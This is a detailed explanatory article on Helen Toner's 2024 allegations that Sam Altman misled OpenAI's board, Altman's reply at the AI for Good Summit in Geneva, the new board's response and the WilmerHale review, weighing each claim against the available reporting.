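# Sam Altman's Reply to Helen Toner at the AI for Good Summit, May 2024

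## The firing and Toner's account of it

Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in a podcast interview released on May 28, 2024 that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had misled the board for years. Altman responded briefly two days later, in an interview at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. Their dispute was about November 2023, when Toner and three other directors fired Altman and, within a week, agreed to his return.

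OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms humans, benefits everyone. A 2019 restructuring let it raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the business, including the power to fire the chief executive.

The board used that power on Friday, November 17, 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that a review by the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors' work. The announcement gave no example. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, that the directors refused to give specific reasons afterwards. On Monday, Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, moved to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had quit in protest.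 Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, and threatened to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the firing, expressed regret and joined the call.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal. According to Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), Altman would return under a new board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair. Toner, Sutskever and another director, Tasha McCauley, would leave. The deal also provided for an independent investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale finished in March 2024. Taylor has since referred to the directors in office before the reinstatement as "the prior board".

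### Who sat on the prior board

Much of Toner's account concerns what "the board" knew, so its membership matters. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax filings, lists nine directors for 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber found that the board did not change that year and that three directors left in 2023 without being replaced.

| Director | Job at OpenAI | November 2022 | November 2023 |
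|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | On the board | On the board until fired |
| Greg Brockman | President | On the board | Chairman until the firing |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | On the board | Voted to fire Altman |
| Adam D'Angelo | None (chief executive of Quora) | On the board | Voted to fire Altman |
| Tasha McCauley | None (technology entrepreneur) | On the board | Voted to fire Altman |
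| Helen Toner | None (AI policy researcher at Georgetown University) | On the board | Voted to fire Altman |
| Reid Hoffman | None (founder of LinkedIn) | On the board | Left in January 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | None (formerly an adviser to OpenAI) | On the board | Left in March 2023 |
| Will Hurd | None (former member of Congress) | On the board | Left in July 2023 |

By November 2023, the board had shrunk from nine members a year earlier to six: three executives and three outsiders. The outsiders needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman, and those four votes would not have been a majority on the nine-member board. Of the four, only D'Angelo stayed on the board under Taylor.

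### What Toner alleged

Toner gave the fullest version of the case for the firing in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), though most of the episode is about AI policy. In a post reproduced in Hetzner's Fortune article, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024), she described the episode as her first long interview since the investigation closed.

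Toner alleged that for years Altman had made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what went on at the company and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". Toner joined the board in September 2021 and served a little over two years; McCauley, according to Piedmont Exedra, had served since November 2018. Toner said she could not share all the examples, without explaining why, and then gave several.

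Toner said that nobody informed the board before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. On the podcast she relied on memory and cited no messages or minutes, though she repeated the claim in a 2026 deposition, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. The claim can hardly be true of every director, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were helping to run the company that launched ChatGPT. Toner presumably meant that nobody told the board as a body, or that nobody told its six outside members. She also didn't say what the board normally heard before a release or whether anyone had mentioned a chatbot project earlier, so listeners couldn't tell how unusual the silence was.

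**The OpenAI Startup Fund** was a venture fund that carried OpenAI's name but legally belonged to Altman until 2024. Toner said that Altman did not tell the board about owning it, while "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Independence mattered at OpenAI, and the announcement of the firing had stressed that most of the board was independent and that the independent directors held no equity. Company records can settle who owned the fund, but it is harder to establish whether Altman told the board, and Toner did not say when or how the directors found out. Toner objected to the nondisclosure, which Altman's claims of having no stake made worse, but did not allege that Altman had made money from the fund.

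Toner said that on "multiple occasions" Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked or what needed to change. This claim bears more directly on the board's mission than her others, but it is also the vaguest. She did not name a process or product, date any of the occasions, or repeat any of Altman's statements. Her wording is also milder here than elsewhere, since "inaccurate" can describe an honest mistake as well as a lie. In May 2024, outsiders had no way to check the claim, and it contained little that Altman could answer in detail.

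**The attempt to remove Toner.** In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a research paper for policymakers that compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic. According to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*, the paper suggested that ChatGPT's launch had undermined OpenAI's own safety efforts by spurring competitors to hurry or bypass their internal reviews. Toner said that after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. Of the four examples Toner listed together, this is the only one in which she plainly accused Altman of lying.

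Other directors heard the alleged lies, so Toner must have learned of them second-hand. On the podcast, Toner did not name those directors or say what Altman had told them, but Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, noted that the claim matched earlier reporting in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Toner also thought that the press had overplayed the episode. Hetzner wrote that matters came to a head after the paper, which makes the firing look like the end of a personal feud. But according to Toner, the incident happened in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing Altman, and was one more blow to their trust.

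Also in October, two executives began telling the directors about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. By Toner's account, they said that they could not trust him, that he was creating a toxic atmosphere and that he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI. They used the phrase "psychological abuse". They saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he could or would change. They also sent screenshots and other documentation of instances in which, they said, Altman had lied or manipulated people.

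This part of the account is the strongest evidence because it includes written material and came from people who worked for Altman and had something to lose. But Toner did not name the executives or describe any of the screenshots to the audience, and volunteered that both executives had since tried to play down what they had told the board. Toner's answer was that these had not been casual conversations. Even if that is true, the two best witnesses were not publicly supporting the story in May 2024.

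**Earlier companies.** To rebut the idea that the firing came down to the personalities on OpenAI's board, Toner finally argued that the trouble was older than OpenAI. Retellings have distorted the details of this argument. She said that Y Combinator, the startup investor where Altman worked before OpenAI, had fired him and hushed it up. She also said that at Loopt, the startup he ran before that, the management team had "apparently" gone to the board twice and asked it to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". She did not say that Loopt's board agreed. Toner cited press reports published since November 2023 for both claims and had no first-hand knowledge of either company to offer, so the claims can be no more reliable than that reporting.

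### The argument from the pattern

Toner did not present any one of these incidents as enough to justify the firing. She said Altman could always give an innocuous-sounding explanation of why an individual case was no big deal or why people had misinterpreted it. After years of this, she said, all four directors who voted to fire him had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

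The board's distrust of Altman led to his dismissal because directors rely on the chief executive as their main source of information about the company. If they have to discount what the chief executive tells them, they can see little of what they are supposed to oversee. Toner acknowledged that some boards exist largely to help the chief executive raise money. But OpenAI's board had the job of putting the public mission ahead of profit, and she called the situation "completely unworkable" for a board like that.

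Toner's argument is reasonable and awkward to answer. Even a good explanation from Altman for the silence about ChatGPT would not refute it, because Toner has already granted that such explanations were always available. Someone could also think that no single incident was a firing offense and still agree that a board in this position needed a new chief executive. Whether each claim is true, whether the conduct was serious and whether it justified the firing are three different questions, and Toner's case for the firing does not require any one incident to have been very serious.

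Toner's account requires actual instances of dishonesty, because a series of real misunderstandings does not add up to dishonesty, however long it gets. The public also saw only the examples that Toner felt able to share, and could not tell whether the rest were stronger or weaker. In favor of the account, four people reached the same conclusion, and one of them, Sutskever, was a senior executive who did not depend on board meetings to know what Altman was like. Sutskever regretted the firing within days, but regretting the decision does not by itself amount to withdrawing the facts behind it.

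According to Toner, distrust also explains why the board acted so abruptly. The directors had tried to set up better structures and processes for dealing with Altman. After several weeks of intensive discussion, they decided to replace him. They expected him to do everything possible to undermine them if he got any hint of the plan, so they told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. As a result, employees and investors had heard no case against Altman when the board announced the firing, and the board declined to make one afterward.

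The staff letter is hard to reconcile with Toner's account of Altman as untrustworthy, because nearly everyone at OpenAI wanted Altman back. Apart from Altman's record at other companies, Toner gave two reasons for this support. The first was that employees heard early on that they had to choose between the destruction of the company and Altman's immediate return, with no accountability and a board of Altman's choosing. Some were about to make a lot of money from a tender offer, in which employees can sell their shares, while others cared about their teams or their work. Toner said that the choice was false and that the eventual settlement matched neither option. The second reason was that employees were afraid. Toner said they had seen Altman retaliate against critics, and that those with the worst experiences found it very hard to speak up once colleagues began calling for Altman's return.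 Toner did not name anyone who had suffered retaliation or describe an instance of it. The first reason is easier to believe, because people who fear for their company will sign a letter to save it even if nobody has done anything sinister. But if the signatures mostly reflect a wish to keep the company alive, they are poor evidence either that Altman had been candid with the board or that the staff were afraid of Altman.

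### The Economist article

On May 26, two days before the podcast came out, Toner and McCauley had drawn a more general lesson in an article in The Economist. As Hetzner reports it, they argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely and ethically, it would have been OpenAI. Their experience had persuaded them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

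This thesis differs from the one on the podcast, and the two support each other less than they might seem to. Dishonesty is a reason to replace a chief executive, but an honest successor would face the same profit incentives. The failed firing connects the two theses. OpenAI's directors used their formal power to put the mission first, but within five days pressure from the staff, Microsoft and other investors had undone the decision. This shows how little a board's legal authority can be worth when employees and investors are ready to leave. It is less clear that the profit motive was the only cause, because the board had also refused to tell anyone its reasons. Toner's remedies on the podcast were fairly modest. They included rules requiring developers of especially advanced systems to report certain information to the government, and public funding for better ways of measuring what AI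 systems can do.

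## What Altman said in Geneva, and what the answer denied

Altman answered Toner at AI for Good, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has run since 2017 to promote uses of AI that serve the UN's development goals. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot Report 2024* (2024), that year's summit took place on May 30 and 31, with the Swiss government as co-convener. Altman appeared on a screen late in the first afternoon. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed him from the stage in front of a full house.

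Thompson's magazine, The Atlantic, and OpenAI had announced a partnership the day before the interview. Under the deal, described in OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), the magazine's articles would appear in ChatGPT with attribution and links, and its product team would get privileged access to OpenAI's technology. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) covered it alongside a similar agreement with Vox Media. Neither man mentions the deal in the session transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). The audience should have heard about it from the stage, though the deal doesn't seem to have made the interview soft. Thompson raised most of the subjects that were embarrassing OpenAI that month, and twice pushed Altman to go on when he wanted to stop.

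### The governance questions before Toner came up

Much of the session was about languages, training data, inequality and whether a chatbot should call itself "I". Safety spending came up because Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, had proposed on the same stage that morning that AI companies spend a dollar on safety for every dollar they spend on making models more powerful. Altman said he didn't know what that meant. He said much of the work on a product like GPT-4 makes it both more useful and safer, and compared it to designing an airplane that has to reach its destination without crashing.

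Sutskever had just left OpenAI, as had Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him. Leike had gone to Anthropic after complaining that safety was taking "a backseat to shiny products". Thompson returned to the airplane comparison and asked Altman to convince the room that the wing wasn't going to fall off. Altman told the audience to look at OpenAI's actions and at the models it had released, which he said were safer than people had thought possible a few years earlier. He also said it would help to move the safety team closer to the researchers building the models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI's Altman sidesteps questions about governance, Johansson at UN AI summit* (2024) describes the same change as OpenAI disbanding the team.

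For his next governance question, Thompson quoted Altman, who had told The New Yorker eight years earlier that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. Altman's reason was that an outsider would reasonably ask why a few people in a company got to decide everyone's future. Thompson asked what he thought of that now. Altman said that something like it would still be good, that OpenAI was still discussing how to implement governance, and that he probably shouldn't say much more. The audience laughed when Thompson asked him to say a little more. "I will pass," Altman said. "I'm sorry."

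### The exchange about Toner

Thompson turned next to the former directors. He summarized the Economist article by Toner and McCauley as a warning against trusting an AI company to govern itself, and called Toner's podcast interview "quite tough". He paraphrased her as saying that oversight at OpenAI was entirely dysfunctional and that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. "Is that accurate?" he asked.

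Altman's reply ran to about 140 words. He began: "I respectfully, but very significantly, disagree with her recollection of events." He then said that Toner "genuinely cares about a good AGI outcome", that he appreciated that about her and that he wished her well. He probably didn't want to get into "a line-by-line refutation here", he said, but went on to offer a few sentences about ChatGPT:

- At its release, ChatGPT was "at the time called a low-key research preview", and OpenAI had not expected what followed.
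- OpenAI had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan" and was working toward it.
- GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, had been available for "I think, about eight months or something like that".
- OpenAI had "long since finished training GPT-4" and was working out a gradual release plan.

Altman closed by repeating that he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Thompson asked whether he would leave it there. "I think so," Altman said, and Thompson changed the subject to humility and humanism.

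The Digital Watch transcript carries a disclaimer that software produced it, and at one point it renders ChatGPT as "Chat2BT", so its wording may not be exact. The Associated Press report confirms the closing sentence, the praise for Toner and the remark about a refutation. It omits the phrase "respectfully, but very significantly", but *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post that goes through Toner's claims one by one, has the same words in its own transcription. The Associated Press also left out the ChatGPT defense, so anyone who read only that report would have thought Altman offered no specifics.

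Toner had accused Altman of lying, but he did not accuse her of lying in return. The word "recollection" fits the compliments around it, since a person can misremember events in good faith. "Very significantly" indicates that he disputed more than a detail, but he did not say which events he thought she had wrong or what had happened instead. He also did not answer the Economist article, whose thesis that profit incentives defeat self-governance is not a recollection.

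### What the ChatGPT defense asserts

ChatGPT was the one example that Altman discussed. Three statements about it are easy to run together:

1. The board knew that GPT-3.5 was already available.
2. The board had discussed a release plan.
3. Somebody told the board, before the launch, that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT.

Altman said only that GPT-3.5 was available, and left listeners to infer that the board knew about it. He said outright that OpenAI had discussed a release plan with the board. He never plainly said that anyone told the board ChatGPT was coming, although Thompson had asked about that. Toner's claim is compatible with everything he did say, because directors can know about a model, talk at length about how to release its successor, and still find out from Twitter that a chatbot went live that day.

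*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* goes further and concludes that Altman "appears to accept this claim". That reading has some support, because most of the defense explains why ChatGPT seemed minor, which would be unnecessary if somebody had mentioned the launch. But Altman had just answered a question about accuracy by saying that he disagreed, and he brought up the talks with the board as if they counted against Toner. He may have meant that the board did know in the sense that mattered, so his answer is neither a clear denial nor an admission.

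#### Could the "release plan" include ChatGPT?

On the reading kindest to Altman, OpenAI wanted to introduce the public gradually to GPT-4, its powerful new model, and a chatbot running on the older, weaker GPT-3.5 was a sensible early step. If the directors had discussed such an approach, Altman could have regarded ChatGPT as a small part of something they already knew about, not as a separate product that needed its own announcement. Later testimony supports the idea that the board was following GPT-4. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that Toner said in a deposition that the directors saw a demonstration of the model in the summer of 2022.

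Altman's wording suggests a narrower plan. He used the phrase "release plan" twice, the second time just after mentioning GPT-4. Digital Watch's transcription has a gradual release plan "to that", while the forum post's has one "for that". "For that" would make it a plan for releasing GPT-4, whereas "to that" leaves more room for intermediate steps, including ChatGPT. A recording might show which word he used, but it wouldn't show what the directors had heard in 2022.

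The chatbot's history also weakens the generous reading. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a February 2023 Forbes account saying that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022 to work on more specialized products, then revived it in November after those products failed to catch on inside the company. If that is right, OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT only weeks before it appeared. Any plan the board discussed in the summer or early fall could have included a chatbot as a possibility, but not the decision to release this one at the end of November. The directors could have known about that decision only if somebody updated them during November, and Altman did not say in Geneva that anybody did.

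Altman did sometimes tell the board about releases at an early stage. Willison also reproduces an email of October 1, 2022, later an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, in which Altman told the directors that OpenAI wanted to build and release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He promised to discuss it further at the next board meeting. The email fits his account of talking to the board about releases. It also makes silence about ChatGPT two months later harder to explain as a general habit of not telling the board about releases, though a plan to give a model away raised strategic questions that a small demo might not.

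#### Do the dates hold up?

Altman's dates are roughly right, and he hedged the one that he was less sure of.

| Date | Event | Altman's description in Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Developers get access to GPT-3.5 | Available for "about eight months" |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training | "Long since" finished |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | A "low-key research preview" |
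| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Release plan still in progress when ChatGPT came out |

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, a little over eight months before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, which is consistent with that date.

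However, few people outside the company could have said at the time that they were using GPT-3.5. AIwire (2022) noted in the week after the launch that OpenAI had not previously announced an update by that name. Developers had been using the technology without the label. Directors may well have known more than the public, but "3.5 was already out" makes the release sound more widely known than it was in November 2022.

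A model is also different from a product. Before ChatGPT, programmers used GPT-3.5 through an interface that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. ChatGPT was a website where anyone could type a question, and OpenAI had further trained the model behind it to hold a conversation, admit mistakes and refuse inappropriate requests. The fact that GPT-3.5 was already available is a decent reason to think that ChatGPT added little new danger, but a weaker reason to think that a board would not want to hear about it. OpenAI's new board made the same GPT-3.5 argument that week.

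"Long since" somewhat overstates the gap for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model finished training in August 2022, three to four months before ChatGPT's launch. But Altman's larger point holds. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey, dates GPT-4's release to March 14, 2023, so when ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had already trained a stronger model but not released it. The company spent the months before GPT-4's release testing it and trying to make it safer. GPT-4 plausibly took up most of the attention that management and the board gave to releases.

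The "low-key" description is the best-supported part of the defense. In launch-day posts that Willison quotes, Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release", although he also predicted that language interfaces would be "a big deal". Thompson's magazine had reported that many employees didn't notice the launch, and that some of those who did bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up in five days.

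All of this helps Altman by making the silence less serious, but it doesn't do much to show whether the silence happened. Failing to mention a demo that your own staff expect to flop is much less serious than hiding the most successful software launch in years, which is what listeners in 2024 would naturally have pictured. Toner had said that Altman always had an innocuous explanation like this ready, though an honest executive with an innocent explanation would give it too.

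### The claims that got only the general denial

Altman answered the rest of Toner's account only with his general disagreement. He did not mention his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, the inaccurate information about safety processes that Toner said he gave the board, or the lies she said he told other directors to get her removed. He also did not mention Y Combinator, Loopt, or the two executives who came to the board in October 2023. The headline of Zeff (2024), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*, had already quoted the executives' phrase.

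Thompson had not asked about any of these, so it would be unfair to treat Altman's silence on the Startup Fund, for example, as a refusal to answer. His general denial probably covers the alleged lies about Toner's seat, which two people could remember differently. It fits other claims badly. Toner was relying on press reports about Loopt, so she had no recollection of her own for him to disagree with. About the executives, Altman could have meant either that they never said such things to the board or that they said them and were wrong. Toner's claim that four directors had stopped believing him described their state of mind, which he could call unreasonable but could hardly correct from memory.

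Altman came closest to addressing the claim about safety processes in his earlier answer about the departing safety staff, but that answer was about how well OpenAI's models behaved in use. Toner had complained that the directors got inaccurate information about the company's procedures, and a company can release well-behaved models while misinforming its board about how it checks them.

### Why he might have declined to go further

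A chief executive with good answers to all these claims could still have stopped where Altman did. Thompson had more questions and, when the exchange ended, only a few minutes left. The audience had come to hear about AI and development, and a point-by-point reply would have repeated accusations that most of them hadn't heard. It would also have meant describing confidential board discussions and perhaps exposing the two executives, whom Toner had not named.

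Litigation was another reason for caution. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI in February 2024. In his complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024) that March, he alleged that the company had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. Any detailed public account of how Altman had dealt with the nonprofit's board could have been used against him in court, and a lawyer would normally advise against giving one without preparation. The worry was realistic. When the case reached trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, and Altman replied "I do not think so", according to the broadcaster DW.

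Altman's caution about Toner reveals little, because he was guarded all afternoon, including about subjects that had nothing to do with her. He passed on a question about the elected governance board. When Thompson asked why one of ChatGPT's voices sounded so much like Scarlett Johansson, he said that it wasn't her voice and that he wasn't sure what else to say.

These reasons explain why he would not go through the list, but they do less to explain the gap in the ChatGPT answer, where he had already chosen to talk about the board. "We told them it was coming" would have been shorter than his "talked a lot with our board about a release plan" and no more revealing. Perhaps he didn't say it because it wasn't true. Or perhaps, eighteen months after the launch and with no records in front of him, he couldn't be sure who had told which director what, and kept to the parts he was confident of.

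## How OpenAI's board and outside commentators responded

OpenAI's new board answered Toner before Altman did. Its chair, Bret Taylor, gave The TED AI Show a statement that came out with the episode on May 28. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* prints the statement. Taylor said the board was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He said WilmerHale had concluded that the prior board did not fire Altman because of worries about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. He added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

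Taylor didn't address whether Toner's examples were true. He didn't say that the prior board had known about ChatGPT, or that Altman had told the directors who the Startup Fund's owner was. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that nothing in the statement contradicted Toner, with one possible exception, and that it looked close to a corroboration. Calling it a near-corroboration goes too far, because a chair who wants a story to end has good reason not to argue over its details, even if he thinks they are wrong.

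Taylor and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard who had joined the board with him, replied to Toner and McCauley's article at greater length in The Economist on May 30, the day of Altman's interview in Geneva. According to Kachwala's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, a Reuters report, the two former directors had stood by Altman's firing and had seen his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs.

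Taylor and Summers wrote that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. Their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review by WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and examined more than 30,000 documents. Toner and McCauley had both given the review "ample input". According to Taylor and Summers, the findings ruled out the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that in six months of nearly daily contact, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

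That last point is first-hand evidence about Altman's conduct in 2024, but it is weak evidence about his conduct in 2022 or 2023, because an executive who has just lost and regained his job in a dispute over candor is likely to be careful with the next board.

On ChatGPT, Taylor and Summers gave much the same defense that Altman gave that day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they argued that ChatGPT was a research project whose success nobody could have foreseen, and that GPT-3.5 was already out. They did not say that anyone told the directors about the launch. Neither man was on the board in 2022, but they had just cited a review of 30,000 documents. They would probably have mentioned a message warning the directors if the review had found one, so their not mentioning one is mild evidence for Toner's account.

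### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024 but not the full findings. A special committee chaired by Taylor and Summers had hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, three weeks after the firing. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

- A breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the firing. Concerns about safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to outsiders did not.
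- The prior board's announcement of November 17 "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons.
- The directors expected the firing to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.
- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns.
- They acted within their "broad discretion" in firing Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

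The two halves of the last finding are compatible. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, and WilmerHale found that this board had acted within that power. It also found that nothing Altman had done obliged the directors to dismiss him. Most of the argument about the firing is over how far his conduct justified it. The summary does not assess this, so the finding is consistent with either a wise decision or a rash one.

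Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that the inquiry had cleared Altman of "any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired". That qualification is accurate and does not rule out lesser wrongdoing, but the headline omits it.

The finding about the November announcement is just as easy to overread. The prior board had announced that Altman was not consistently candid. WilmerHale confirmed that this was the directors' real reason, which counts against theories that candor was a cover for something else, but it did not say that they were right about him. Taylor told reporters in March, according to OODA Loop (2024), that the review had also "concluded the board acted in good faith", but a board acting in good faith can still be mistaken. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* likewise points out that the published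 wording on the loss of trust gives neither its cause nor a view on whether it was justified.

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" does not settle whether he was candid with the board. The finding would imply that he had not lied if lying to a board always required dismissal. Mowshowitz holds something close to that view, at least for a chief executive who lies to change who sits on the board. But WilmerHale probably meant "mandate" in a legal sense, as the evaluation suggests, and the evaluation could not establish whether the lies Toner alleged would legally require dismissal.

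Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that OpenAI gave few specifics and kept the report from employees, the press and the public. The evaluation described this as normal for an internal investigation and called the complaint somewhat ironic, since their own board had also explained itself poorly. Both observations are fair. Still, OpenAI's summary came from a new board that had just decided to keep Altman. It probably contains no outright falsehoods, but that board chose what to include.

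### Whether the new board answered Toner

In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, accused Taylor and Summers of attacking a straw man. He pointed out that the prior board had never said it fired Altman over an immediate safety problem. It had cited a lack of candor from the first day, and Toner's complaints on the podcast were about lying and withheld information. Marcus also noted that Taylor and Summers never used the word "candor" in their article and wrote about trustworthiness only in connection with software.

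Toner's earlier statements support Marcus. After stepping down in November 2023, she wrote on X, as Fortune (2023) reported, that the decision to fire Altman was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she called reports that a research breakthrough known as Q* had influenced the board "totally false". Toner does not seem to have replied publicly that spring to Altman's Geneva answer or to the new board. But before WilmerHale finished its work, she had already conceded part of what Taylor and Summers were now citing against her.

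Taylor and Summers also went beyond the finding they relied on. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale addressed why the directors acted. Taylor and Summers said it had rejected the idea that a safety concern *necessitated* replacing Altman, but that is a claim about whether the directors should have acted, which their motives don't determine.

In the new board's defense, Toner and McCauley had written about the loss of safety staff, and Toner had accused Altman of misinforming the board about safety processes. A reader could easily have thought that safety was behind the firing.

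The new board's better argument is that people who knew the findings kept Altman. Toner and McCauley had put their case to WilmerHale, so the investigators heard both sides. Taylor said the board unanimously concluded that Altman was the right leader, and its members included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him. It is hard to imagine these directors vouching for Altman in public if WilmerHale had found flagrant, provable lies. This counts against the gravest version of Toner's account, but less against a moderate version, because by March 2024 every director had seen that firing Altman could lead to a mass departure of employees. A director could doubt his candor and still think that keeping him was the smaller risk.

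### How commentators weighed the claims

Commentators mostly agreed about ChatGPT, even when they disagreed about Altman. Mowshowitz believed Toner but thought that failing to tell the board about the launch was minor by itself, given how little anyone expected of it. Companies should tell their boards even about a research preview, he wrote, "but corners get cut". The evaluation accepted the claim as true, but held that calling it misconduct would require evidence that Altman had broken a rule or a clear expectation set by the board, and nobody had produced any. Marcus was less forgiving, arguing that the board should have known about ChatGPT in advance because it was a new consumer product that gave a false impression of humanity.

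Mowshowitz also asked for clarification of Toner's wording and reported that Altman had withheld information about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund but had not lied about either. Many listeners would have taken these examples for lies because Toner gave them immediately after saying "outright lying."

Disagreement about the fund was sharper. OpenAI had said in February 2024 that it put the fund in Altman's name as a quick, temporary arrangement, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. The evaluation found no public statement in which Altman claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. The closest was his 2023 Senate testimony, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Marcus cited the same testimony as proof that Altman had said more or less what Toner alleged. The testimony is weak evidence for either position, because equity is only one kind of financial interest and Toner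 may have meant things that Altman told the directors in private.

Opinion was most divided over Altman's alleged lies about Toner's board seat, which Mowshowitz considered the worst offense. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* collects the press accounts. The New York Times reported that Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal reported more mildly that Altman had left a misleading perception. The directors compared notes on these conversations, but nobody had published the notes, and Toner was the only named person making the accusation.

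The evaluation therefore called the claim unproven and leaned toward the view that Altman had not made an egregious attempt to mislead anyone, largely because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the new directors stood by him. This is weak evidence, because Nadella had an enormous financial interest in OpenAI and could have backed Altman even if he had misled people, as the evaluation concedes.

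Press reports identified Toner's two unnamed executives as Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever's lawyer denied that Sutskever had approached the board, and Murati's lawyer denied that Murati had approached it to get Altman fired. Murati told staff that she had given directors feedback only when they asked for it, and that Altman had already heard all of it.

These disagreements reflect different views on how much a series of doubtful incidents should count together. Mowshowitz thought the pattern was what counted, and warned that people shown a long list of offenses tend to judge it by a single item, sometimes the weakest. The evaluation's author searched the list for one conclusive piece of evidence, found none, and ended up thinking slightly better of Altman than before the podcast. The author accepted that a pattern could be enough, but only with solid evidence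 of several moderately serious lapses.

The author also argued that a journalist could find five employees at almost any large company who would anonymously call the chief executive manipulative. That is a good reason to discount general complaints about a toxic culture, but it explains little about why four of six directors voted to remove Altman. The author also noted one complaint that was not anonymous, from Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years. Irving wrote that Altman had always been nice to him but "lied to me on various occasions".

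Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, took a middle position. He thought the prior board meant well and did not deserve hatred, but was wrong to fire Altman because the problems were not severe enough. He said this had not been obvious at the time. He also argued that even if the firing had been right, the directors owed employees and other stakeholders a clear and convincing explanation. As an employee, Achiam was not neutral, but Mowshowitz, who was far more hostile to Altman, agreed that the directors should have explained their decision. Mowshowitz pointed out that they had discussed the firing for weeks and could have used that time to get written statements from the two executives.

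### The Y Combinator dispute

Toner said that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, denied this on X on May 30, and Gizmodo added his denial to its report on the podcast. Graham said that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and co-founder, told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI. Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote.

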